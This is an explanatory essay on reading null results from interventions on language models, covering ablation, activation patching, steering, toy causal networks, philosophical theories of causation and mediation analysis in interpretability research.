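# When No Effect Means No Role: Reading Null Results from Interventions on Language Models

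## How researchers intervene on a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation, rely heavily on experiments in which they run the model on a prompt, change one part of the computation, and check whether the output changes. Often it doesn't. Sometimes this is because the part had no role in the answer. In other cases the model does use the part but the experiment could not reveal it, for example because a second part supplies the same information.

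An intervention gives a *null result* when the measured output does not detectably change. How much a researcher can conclude from a null result depends on exactly what they changed and what they measured afterwards.

### What is inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and looks up a learned vector, the *embedding*, for each one. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each token position. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

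A layer does not replace the vector that arrives; it adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. At any depth it is just the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer makes two additions. One comes from an attention block, the other from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the stream after layer l as

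zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the output of the attention block and mₗ the output of the MLP.

Information moves from one position to another only through attention. Each attention block has several *heads* that run in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from their residual streams, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the stream at the given position. Later positions always get a weight of zero, so the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt, while the first token's vector depends only on the first token. The heads' outputs are added together, so researchers can switch off one head and leave the others running.

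After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an *unembedding* matrix. This gives one number, a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again.

Because the stream is a sum, whatever a layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them subtracts it, and a dozen later components may all use it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A head often works in only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream and never interact. Some recent designs add further routes. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) describes one in which a layer can also draw selectively on the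 outputs of earlier blocks.

### Overwriting a variable

In a *forward pass*, meaning one run through all the layers, each *activation* (an intermediate value that the network computes) is a deterministic function of earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues therefore treat the network's computation as a causal graph, in which earlier variables determine later ones. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an intervention on such a graph. In its basic form, an intervention replaces the function that normally computes a variable with a constant and leaves all the other functions unchanged. This is usually written do(A = a′), where A is the variable and a′ is the constant.

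As a toy example of an intervention, let a = 2x, b = a + 3 and y = a + b. An input of x = 1 gives a = 2, b = 5 and y = 7. If we then overwrite a with 0, the input stays at 1, b becomes 3 and y becomes 3.

A *component* is any part of the computation that a researcher can change separately. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys components ranging from single neurons to attention heads, whole layers, and directions in activation space that don't line up with any particular neuron. A component can also be limited to one token position, since a researcher can overwrite a head's output at one token and leave it unchanged at the others. The model then recomputes everything downstream of the change, which in a transformer means the later layers at that position and at the positions after it.

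An intervention can have no effect for a trivial reason. For example, the last layer's output at an early token has no path to the prediction at the end of the prompt, so overwriting it cannot change the predicted next word, whatever information it holds.

### Four ways to change an activation

*Ablation* replaces a component's activation with a value meant to remove what the component contributes. The simplest value is zero, but researchers also use the component's average activation over many inputs, its activation on some other input, or an optimised constant. The choice matters because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.

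*Activation patching* copies a component's activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of finding where a model processes the landmark in "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces, say, the output of one MLP with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP's output carried information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every other MLP.

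Patching is more precise than ablation. An activation can carry many facts at once (the text is in English, it states where something is, and that thing is the Colosseum). Ablation disturbs all of them, whereas a patch changes only what differs between the two prompts. The drawback is that the Louvre patch will show no effect at a component that deals with English, even if the model could not answer without that component.

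*Steering* adds a chosen vector to an activation, usually the residual stream at one layer, to push behaviour in a given direction. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the second activation from the first. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient c and added it to the stream while the model processed another prompt, so that h became h + c(h₊ − h₋). The model then continued a prompt that began "I hate you because" as a declaration of love. The original activation remains part of the sum, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may therefore have a large effect on another.

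*Adding noise* means adding random numbers to an activation. Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examines a version that adds noise to the embeddings of the prompt's key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if the noise is only slightly weaker, the model can still recover the correct answer.

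### Measuring whether the output changed

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of just three tokens. In a normal run on the earlier prompt, "The Colosseum is in", it gives "Rome" a logit of 4, "Paris" 1 and "London" 0. Intervention A lowers the logit of "Rome" by 2. Intervention B lowers the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" by 3 each.

| | Normal run | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (Rome, Paris, London) | 4, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, −2, 0 |
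| Probability of "Rome" | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on this prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability of "Rome" | −0.07 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| Logit difference, Rome minus Paris | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| KL divergence from the normal run | 0 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

*Accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the correct token has the highest probability. *Log-probability* is the natural logarithm of the correct token's probability. The *logit difference* is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* compares the whole output distribution after the intervention with the original one. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the token's original probability times the logarithm of its original probability divided by its new one. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

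By accuracy, both interventions are null results. The logit difference registers A and misses B completely, since B costs both cities the same amount.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add to the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of the stream, so a component that adds 2 to a logit adds about that much whatever the other components do. The same increase can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They still recommend computing several measures. They are particularly wary of accuracy in exploratory work, because many components usually contribute to an answer, and one that matters may not be enough alone to change whether the answer is correct. For patching experiments, Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference so that 0 is the score of the corrupted run without the patch and 1 is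 the score of the clean run.

"No effect" means that a particular edit did not change a particular metric over a particular set of prompts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that an intervention supports claims of this specific kind. Claims about *the* mechanism behind a behaviour need more evidence.

### Reasoning text, latent tokens and soft prompts

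Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on parts of the model's input. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the trace is another set of variables between question and answer. A researcher can delete a step, replace it with filler or change a number in it, then let the model continue to its answer.

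Some models do part of their reasoning in vectors instead of text. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built a system named Coconut that skips choosing a word and feeds the final hidden vector at one position directly back in as the input embedding for the next. Such a vector is called a *latent token*. Training starts from ordinary written reasoning and replaces written steps with latent tokens in stages. Only the text after the latent tokens counts towards the training objective, so a latent token need not encode the step it replaced. Researchers also can't read a latent token directly, so they depend more on experiments such as overwriting it with zeros or with the latent token from another question.

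A *soft prompt* is a sequence of learned vectors placed in the model's input, the same for every question in a task. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put these vectors before the embedded text and trained them while keeping the model's own weights frozen. A soft prompt of five vectors for a model with 11 billion parameters contains 20,480 numbers. Lester and colleagues did not find the learned vectors interpretable, apart from some resemblance to the words used to initialize them. Here too, a researcher can remove or replace a vector and see whether the answers change.

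### When two null results look the same

Suppose a model's output, C, is 1 whenever at least one of the components A and B is 1, and another component, D, feeds into nothing. On an input where A, B and D are all 1, setting A to 0 leaves C at 1 because B is still 1. Setting D to 0 also leaves C at 1. Neither intervention changes the output, although the model uses A to compute it and does not use D.

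Setting B to 0 first distinguishes the two cases. Removing A then flips the output, while removing D still has no effect. D is *idle*, meaning that no setting of it changes the output, whatever values the other components have. A is *redundant*, meaning that it carries information another component also supplies.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an OR gate of this kind to illustrate how backup attention heads behave in real transformers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that two components can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same zero effect when ablated alone, even though only one of them becomes important once another part is removed. No refinement of those single-component measurements will tell them apart. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, gives the standard reading of an unchanged output: "the relevant information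 was encoded elsewhere". For A in the OR gate, this is only half true, because the information was in both A and B.

The difference matters for *pruning*, the removal of parts to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, cites earlier work in which many transformer heads and layers could be removed with little loss. But if A and B each pass that test separately and an engineer therefore deletes both, the model loses the behaviour. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) also stresses that zeroing a component in a finished model is not the same as training a model without it, and that real pruning would need further training to recover performance. Ablation results can help identify which removals are risky, but they are fallible.

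Researchers who try to explain a behaviour by its *circuit*, the set of components that together produce it, often decide what belongs in the circuit by testing components one at a time. The automated search method ACDC discards every connection whose patching changes the task metric by less than a threshold, so null results determine what the explanation leaves out. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that an account of a circuit can fit every one-at-a-time measurement and still mispredict what happens when two heads change together. Components downstream of an ablation may also restore part of the lost output, which is called *compensation* or self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that this can make an ablated component look less important than it is. They say that tests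 of unlearning, which check whether a model has really lost some piece of knowledge, also depend on this inference from effect to importance.

Anyone who reads a model's reasoning trace to check on the model needs to know whether the answer depends on the text. Hao and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model may write one chain of reasoning and reach its answer by a different process. If a researcher deletes a step and the answer stays the same, this mismatch may be the reason. Or the model may have used the step originally and, after the deletion, got the same fact from the question or an earlier sentence, much as C could still get its value from B. In the second case, a reader who took the null result at face value would dismiss a trace that fairly recorded how the model reached its answer.

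## What it means for a component to be idle

A component is *idle* if changing its value never changes the output, whatever the settings of the other components, including settings nobody has tried.

To make this exact, let X be a set of inputs and m a measure of the output. Choose any group W of other components (possibly an empty one), fix the group at some values w, and let the rest of the network recompute. A component c is idle, relative to X, m and a range R of such settings, if

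m(x | do(c = v, W = w)) = m(x | do(c = v′, W = w))

for every input x in X, every setting W = w in R, and every pair of values v and v′. Two outputs of a real network are seldom equal to the last decimal, so in practice a researcher would ask only that they differ by less than some tolerance.

A component may be idle relative to one choice of X, m and R but not another. A head that helps only with dates may be idle on prompts that contain no dates. A head that adds the same amount to two logits is idle if m is their difference, but perhaps not if m is the KL divergence.

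The group W must be able to leave some components free. Suppose e = c and y = e. Changing c has no effect on y while a researcher holds e fixed, but y follows c exactly once e can recompute. If the definition required fixing every other component, c would count as idle. The philosopher Hitchcock (2001) gives a similar rule for a single equation in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. X does not belong in the equation for Z if changing X never changes Z, whatever values the other variables take. The definition of idle extends this rule to a whole network.

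People are most likely to disagree about what R should contain. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts in an antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. The antidote is idle if R contains only what the assassin actually did, but it decides whether the victim lives if R also contains the setting in which the assassin goes ahead. Similarly, whether a backup component that does nothing on normal runs is idle depends on whether R includes runs where the backup is needed.

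Nobody can check a wide range R completely. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 144 attention heads. When testing one head, even if each of the other 143 could only be on or off, there would be about 10⁴³ settings to try for each input. Null results therefore only partly support the claim that a head is idle, however many there are, and a single counterexample refutes it.

### Six small networks

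The alternatives to idleness are easiest to distinguish in networks small enough to compute by hand. Each of the six networks below has an input x, a component of interest c and an output y. Unless otherwise stated, b = x and c = x. All six give y = 1 when x = 1.

In the *unused* network, y = b. The network computes c, but no other equation contains it, so c is idle on every input and under every setting.

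In the *redundant* network, y = max(b, c). This is the OR gate again. Because b and c supply the same information, removing either alone does not change y.

In the *compensated* network, y = c + d, where d = x − c. On a normal run c is 1 and d is 0, so the whole output comes from c. If a researcher sets c to 0, d rises to 1 and y remains 1. Unlike b in the redundant network, which has the same value before and after the ablation, d changes in response to it. McGrath and colleagues make this distinction for language models, which they say have both redundancy and active self-repair. A researcher who records the other components during the ablation can often tell redundancy from self-repair.

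In the *cancelled* network, y = b + c − e, where e = c. Component c adds 1 to the output directly and takes 1 away through e. A component is cancelled if its effects along separate paths add up to zero.

A component is *stable* if the model uses it but small changes to its value do not change its effect on the output. In the stable network, y is 1 if c is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

In the *placeholder* network, c is 1 on every input and y = b·c. All the information in y comes from b, but y still depends on c being 1. A placeholder is a component whose presence may matter even though its value carries no information about the particular input.

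The table gives y under five tests, all on the input x = 1. The noise test lowers c to 0.9. The swap replaces c with its value from a run on x = 0. Freezing sets c to 0 while holding the other components at their values from the normal run. For joint ablation, the table gives y with only a partner component set to 0, then with both the partner and c set to 0.

| Network | Small noise | Zeroing | Swap from x = 0 | Zeroing, others frozen | Joint ablation: partner alone, then both |
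|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | b: 0, then 0 |
| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | b: 1, then 0 |
| Compensated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | d: 1, then 0 |
| Cancelled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | e: 2, then 1 |
| Stable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no partner |
| Placeholder | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | b: 0, then 0 |

No single test separates the unused component from all the others. Zeroing gives the same result for the unused, redundant, compensated and cancelled networks. The swap gives the same result for those four and for the placeholder, because it replaces a 1 with another 1. Freezing distinguishes the unused component from every other component except the redundant one, which still looks unused because b remains at 1. Joint ablation shows that the redundant component is used, but it makes the placeholder look unused, because removing b leaves the placeholder nothing to multiply. A researcher can identify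 the unused component among these six by running both freezing and joint ablation.

That depends on choosing the right partner. In the cancelled network, zeroing b brings y to 0, and zeroing c as well leaves it at 0. Someone who tried b as the partner, but not e, would get another null result.

Small choices in the set-up can also affect the result. If the noise had raised c to 1.1 instead of lowering it to 0.9, y would have risen to 1.1 in the redundant network and stayed at 1 in the unused one. The result also depends on the input. When x = 0, setting c to 1 raises y from 0 to 1 in the redundant network but changes nothing in the unused, compensated and cancelled networks.

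Researchers can easily misread a joint ablation if they compare it only with the normal run. Zeroing b and c in the unused network takes y from 1 to 0, but b alone accounts for the whole drop. Zeroing c and e in the cancelled network leaves y at 1, which suggests that neither does anything, but zeroing e alone doubles the output. Gong and colleagues avoid this problem by computing an *interaction*, which is the effect of removing two components together minus the effects of removing each one alone. It is 0 for b and c in the unused network and 1 for the pairs in the redundant, compensated and cancelled networks. For the placeholder it is −1, because removing either b or c eliminates the whole output and removing both has no further effect.

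If d = b − e, then c + d equals b + c − e, so the compensated network is the cancelled network with b and e merged into one component, d. But d stays at 0 until somebody removes c, while e offsets c on every run. Whether a researcher finds compensation or cancellation can therefore depend on how they divide the network into components.

### Causes on which the effect does not depend

In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) defined causal dependence with two conditionals. An event e depends on an event c if e would have occurred had c occurred, and would not have occurred had c not occurred. Mueller and colleagues trace the interventions used in interpretability research back to this idea. When both events did occur, only the second conditional is in doubt, and an ablation is one way to test it.

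Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not necessary for it, because of cases of *preemption*. In these cases, one event causes an effect and thereby prevents another event that would otherwise have caused it, so the effect depends on neither event. In Hitchcock's example, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot causes the victim's death, even though the victim would have died without it.

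Let T stand for the trainee's shot, S for the supervisor's shot and V for the victim's death, where each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then S = 1 − T and V = max(T, S). In the actual case, T = 1, S = 0 and V = 1. Setting T to 0 makes S equal 1, so V is still 1. This is the compensated network on the input x = 1, with different variable names.

Lewis and Hitchcock both conclude that the trainee's shot caused the death, but for different reasons. Lewis looks for a chain of dependence. The death depends on the bullet in flight, because if the bullet vanished in mid-air, the trainee would still have fired and the supervisor would still have held back. The bullet in turn depends on the trainee's shot. Hitchcock doesn't need an intermediate event like the bullet. He holds S at its actual value of 0 and sets T to 0, which gives V = 0. He calls the path from T to V an *active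 route* because the outcome depends on T when the variables on the other paths keep their actual values.

Hitchcock's route corresponds to the freezing test, and Lewis's to intervening further along the path. Suppose the compensated network had a relay g between c and the output, so that g = c and y = g + d. Setting g to 0 leaves d at 0, because d depends on c, not g, so y falls to 0. This intervention reveals the role of c because it is downstream of c and so doesn't trigger the compensation.

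Neither approach handles *overdetermination*, where two causes are on a par. In Schaffer's (2003) example, two rocks are thrown at the same target and neither arrives first. Lewis set symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them. Hitchcock acknowledges that his test finds no active route in such a case, where Z is 1 if either X or Y is 1. The redundant network has this structure, so freezing fails on it.

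Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition that does cover the symmetrical case. X = x is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. Both X = x and the outcome actually happened.
2. There is some contingency, meaning a setting of other variables, under which changing X changes the outcome. The contingency must not interfere with the process that led to the outcome: with X at its actual value, the outcome must still occur.
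3. X is minimal, so that no part of it would meet the other two conditions alone.

In one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match would be enough to burn it down. Suppose the second arsonist drops no match. The fire now depends on the first match, so the first match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Halpern and Pearl describe this as revealing a latent dependence. Joint ablation, read correctly, applies the same procedure to a network by removing c's partner and then testing whether c makes a difference.

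Halpern later tightened the definition so that a contingency may only hold variables at the values they actually had, which rules out considering what would happen without the second match. Under this version, neither match alone is a cause of the fire, but the two together are, and each is "part of a cause". This version also separates the three small networks, which a researcher would want to tell apart. It makes c = 1 a cause of y = 1 in the compensated network, part of a cause in the redundant one, and neither in the unused one.

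The definitions are still changing. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several revisions, including Sander Beckers's proposal that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Under that proposal, the redundant component is again a cause, because c = 1 is sufficient by itself. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, writes that even the exact meaning of "preemption" and "overdetermination" tends to be elusive.

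Interpretability researchers can set aside much of this dispute. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) argues that in many of the contested examples, everyone agrees on what would happen under each change and disagrees only about which pattern to call a "cause". He thinks nothing important depends on that choice. For the redundant network, the useful report is that removing c alone leaves y at 1, while removing both b and c lowers it to 0. This describes the experiment more informatively than calling c "unused" or "causal".

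The placeholder raises a separate issue, which Halpern and Pearl illustrate with oxygen. A forest fire needs oxygen, but most people explaining a fire take it for granted and look for a match or a lightning bolt. If the causal model has no variable for oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause in that model. They suggest that someone studying fires on Mount Everest might well include that variable. The constant c = 1 in the placeholder network is like the oxygen. It doesn't explain why one input gives 1 and another gives 0, but the output disappears without it. A researcher who only swaps activations between inputs has, in effect, treated the constant as part of the background.

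### When paths cancel

A component can also affect the output along two paths that work against each other. The standard example, from Germund Hesslow in 1976, is that birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, through their effect on the blood. They also lower that risk by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. In the version that Hitchcock discusses, the pills lower the risk overall for young non-smoking women who could otherwise become pregnant.

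The two paths could also balance exactly. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, sets out the arithmetic for the linear case. Let a treatment X affect a mediator M, and let both affect an outcome Y. With different letters, and without the terms for outside influences, the equations are

M = pX

Y = qM + rX

The effect through the mediator is pq, the effect by the direct path is r, and the total effect is pq + r. If r = −pq, changing X does nothing to Y, although X influences Y by both paths. In the cancelled network, c is the treatment and e is the mediator, with p = 1, q = −1 and r = 1. (When X and M interact, the total no longer splits into two parts that simply add up, and separating them takes the more careful definitions of natural direct and indirect effects.)

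*Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a book by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines about inferring causal graphs from statistical data, excludes such cases by assumption. Its *faithfulness* condition requires that two variables be statistically independent only where the structure of the graph makes them so, which rules out independence that arises because opposing effects happen to balance. A researcher who concludes from "changing c did nothing" that no path leads from c to the output makes a similar assumption about an experiment instead of a correlation.

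The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact balance would be a coincidence. If p, q and r can take any value in a continuous range, the chance that r equals −pq exactly is zero. This defence is weaker for null results in neural networks for several reasons.

Experiments have limited precision, so two effects that nearly cancel can produce a null result. Suppose the effects along the two paths are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The chance that they cancel exactly is zero, but the chance that their sum is within 0.1 of zero is nearly 10%.

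Training adjusts a network's weights together to improve the output, so the weights are not independent of one another. If the best output requires a later component to offset an earlier one, the balance between them results from training rather than coincidence. Similarly, the weather constantly affects a house with a thermostat, but the indoor temperature may hardly vary with the outdoor temperature because the heating is designed to make up the difference.

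Faithfulness can also fail without cancellation. In the redundant network, b and c are equal on every input. Once b is known, c provides no further information about y, so c looks irrelevant in the data even though the equation for y contains it. Components of a neural network are deterministic functions of the input, and such exact or near-exact copies are possible.

A component can have zero total effect but nonzero effects along separate paths. By the definition above, such a component is not idle as long as R includes freezing. In the cancelled network, for example, setting c to 0 while holding e at 1 lowers y to 0.

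One could reasonably object that the combination of c = 0 and e = 1 exists only because the researcher forced it, since the network on its own always has e = c. Halpern describes a similar problem with a railway switch. An engineer flips the switch, and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If we hold "the train took the left-hand track" at its actual value, false, and undo the flip, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause of its arrival. To fix this, Halpern adds judgements of normality. A world in which a train doesn't follow its switch is less normal than the actual one and may not be a fair comparison. Someone who similarly restricts R to combinations of values that the network produces by itself can consistently call c idle.

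Weinberger faces the same question in deciding whether to draw an arrow from X to Y when the net effect is zero in one population but not in others. He says the answer is not obvious, draws the arrow, and notes that his argument does not depend on this choice.

The choice should depend on what the researcher wants to know. Hitchcock imagines a woman who avoids the pill for fear of thrombosis, although going without it puts her at greater risk. She should look at the net effect, while a company trying to make a safer pill should look at the effect through the blood, since it might be able to remove that part.

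An engineer who wants to delete c from the cancelled network and change nothing else can likewise rely on the total effect. It is not enough for someone who wants to explain how the network works, or who may edit e later, because c raises the output from 1 to 2 once e is gone. It is therefore clearer to say that such a component has *zero total effect* on the tested inputs, and to reserve "idle" for components that also have no effect under freezing and joint ablation.

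### From a null result to idleness

The inference from "no effect" to "no role" has the following form:

1. The intervention removed what c contributes.
2. The change to c was large enough.
3. The measure would have registered an effect.
4. Nothing else took over.
5. The test inputs include those on which the model uses c.
6. The intervention came before other components had read the information in c.
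7. The output did not change.

Therefore c is idle.

The argument is that if the model used c, an intervention that met the first six conditions would have changed the output. The output did not change, so the model does not use c. Researchers observe line 7 directly, but they have to establish the other six premises some other way. If one of those six is false, the experiment doesn't settle whether the model uses c.

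*The intervention removed what c contributes.* This condition excludes replacement values that preserve the contribution. In the placeholder network, a swap replaces a 1 with another 1. Replacing c with its mean can cause the same problem. If four out of five test inputs to the stable network have x = 1, the mean of c is 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5. A researcher who substitutes this mean will find that y is still 1 on every input with x = 1, and may conclude that c has no effect on y, even though c alone determines y.

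*The change was large enough.* This premise excludes the stable component. Lowering c from 1 to 0.9, 0.8 or 0.6 has no effect on y, while lowering it to 0.4 changes y from 1 to 0. Repeating the intervention at 0.9 would give the same null result every time. The change to c must be large in the directions that later components are sensitive to, because a vector can move a long way in other directions without affecting them.

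*The measure would have registered an effect.* This premise rules out effects on unrecorded parts of the output and effects that the measure rounds away. Suppose a researcher lowers c to 0.6 in the placeholder network, which brings y down to 0.6, but records only whether y is above 0.5. The output has fallen by 40%, but the record shows no change. If the measure is noisy, the premise also requires enough test cases to detect an effect of the size that matters.

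*Nothing else took over.* This premise excludes the redundant component, for which b supplies the same information, and the compensated one, for which d makes up the loss. It must also exclude cancellation, where removing c also removes the opposing contribution of e. This is the most demanding of the six premises, because a null result from a single ablation covers only the setting in which all the other components run normally. Idleness is a claim about every setting in R, so the premise has to cover the rest. Freezing and joint ablation can support it, but only for the partners tested.

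*The test inputs include those on which the model uses c.* This condition rules out cases where the model uses c, but not on any of the test inputs. In the stable network, c is 0 whenever x = 0. Zeroing it on those inputs replaces 0 with 0, so a test set of only such inputs would give a perfect null result. Averaging over a mixed test set causes a milder version of the same problem. If c matters on 1 input in 100, an ablation that ruins the answer on that input lowers average accuracy by at most one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise.

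*The intervention came before other components had read the information.* This condition excludes edits made too late. Suppose an attention head in layer 10 copies a fact from an early token to the last one. Overwriting the early token's vector in layer 12 doesn't change the copy, so the answer stays the same even though the fact came from that token. The same error can occur with reasoning traces. If a researcher deletes a step after the model has used it to write the next one, the later step may still state the result.

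An edit can produce a null result because it comes too early or too late. In the compensated network with the relay g, setting c to 0 early enough for d to respond doesn't change the output, and neither does overwriting c after both d and g have read it. Only an edit that reaches g but not d shows that the output came from c.

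## Which causal effect an activation patch measures

When a researcher patches a component and the output stays the same, one causal effect of that component is zero, but its other effects may still be large. The effect a patch measures depends on the pair of prompts and on which of the two runs receives the patch.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The definitions of direct and indirect effects come from medicine. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014), researchers discussed these effects only informally until the epidemiologist James Robins published a formal model in 1986. Robins and Sander Greenland published a more general analysis in 1992. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) then gave the definitions that most interpretability researchers start from.

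Pearl's example is a drug that gives patients a headache, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease itself, and it may also strengthen or weaken the drug. Let X be 1 if a patient gets the drug, let M be 1 if the patient takes aspirin, and let Y(x, m) be the chance of recovery. M is the *mediator*, the variable through which part of the drug's effect passes. Suppose the chances are as follows (the numbers are invented):

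| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% | 25% |
| Drug | 30% | 60% |

M(x) is the aspirin a patient would take under treatment x. If patients take aspirin only when they get the drug, then M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1.

The *total effect* lets aspirin use follow the drug as it normally would:

TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points

The *controlled direct effect* fixes aspirin at a level m that the researcher chooses. If everyone takes it,

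CDE(1) = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = 60 − 25 = 35

The *natural direct effect* gives the drug but keeps aspirin at the level the patient would have taken without it:

NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 30 − 20 = 10

The *natural indirect effect* withholds the drug but gives the aspirin that the patient would have taken with it:

NIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 25 − 20 = 5

There is no controlled indirect effect, because the direct path from drug to disease contains no variable that a researcher could hold fixed to block it.

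The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 15 points, although the total effect is 40. The other 25 come from an interaction, since the drug works much better with aspirin. Pearl describes an extreme case in which a patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, and so is the natural indirect effect if aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. Yet the treatment cures the patient, and it needs the aspirin to do so. A natural indirect effect of zero therefore does not show that the mediator is unnecessary.

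### From patients to neurons

Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because a researcher would have to observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, a point Pearl credits to Robins and Greenland. This problem does not arise with a language model, because a researcher can run it on two prompts and combine values from the two runs.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2 and several other models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Earlier researchers had switched neurons on and off, but Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularising causal methods in interpretability. Vig and colleagues treated the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed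 "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to its value from the "man" run. Raising the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28 this way would give an indirect effect of 1. In one test on GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

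Activation patching measures the natural indirect effect, which is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The patched run gives the first term, the outcome when the model runs on prompt 0 but the component takes the value it has on prompt 1. An ordinary run on prompt 0 gives the second term.

Interpretability researchers often use "indirect effect" more loosely. Mueller and colleagues' formula allows any replacement value, including zero or a mean over many inputs. But if no prompt gives the component that value, the result measures only how the output responds to the component, not how much of a prompt's effect passes through it.

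Patching a component also measures its effects through later components. Suppose head A raises a logit directly, and a later head B reads A's output and changes the same logit. Patching A measures the sum of both effects. To separate them, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend *path patching*, which gives the patched value to one chosen later component and the original value to the others.

### Two links that must both hold

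A component mediates the effect of a prompt change only if the prompt change alters the component and that alteration changes the output. In the linear equations used earlier for cancelling paths, M = pX and Y = qM + rX, p is the prompt's effect on the component and q is the component's effect on the output. The patch measures the indirect effect, pq, which is zero both when the prompt change doesn't alter a component that affects the output (p = 0, q = 5) and when it alters a component that doesn't affect the output (p = 5, q = 0).

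If p = 0, the component has the same value on both prompts, so the patch changes nothing and does not test whether the model uses the component. This is why the Louvre patch described earlier cannot find components that deal with English. The placeholder in the small networks above also has p = 0.

If q = 0, the component changed but the output did not. This is evidence about whether the model uses the component, although the component could still be redundant, compensated, cancelled or stable.

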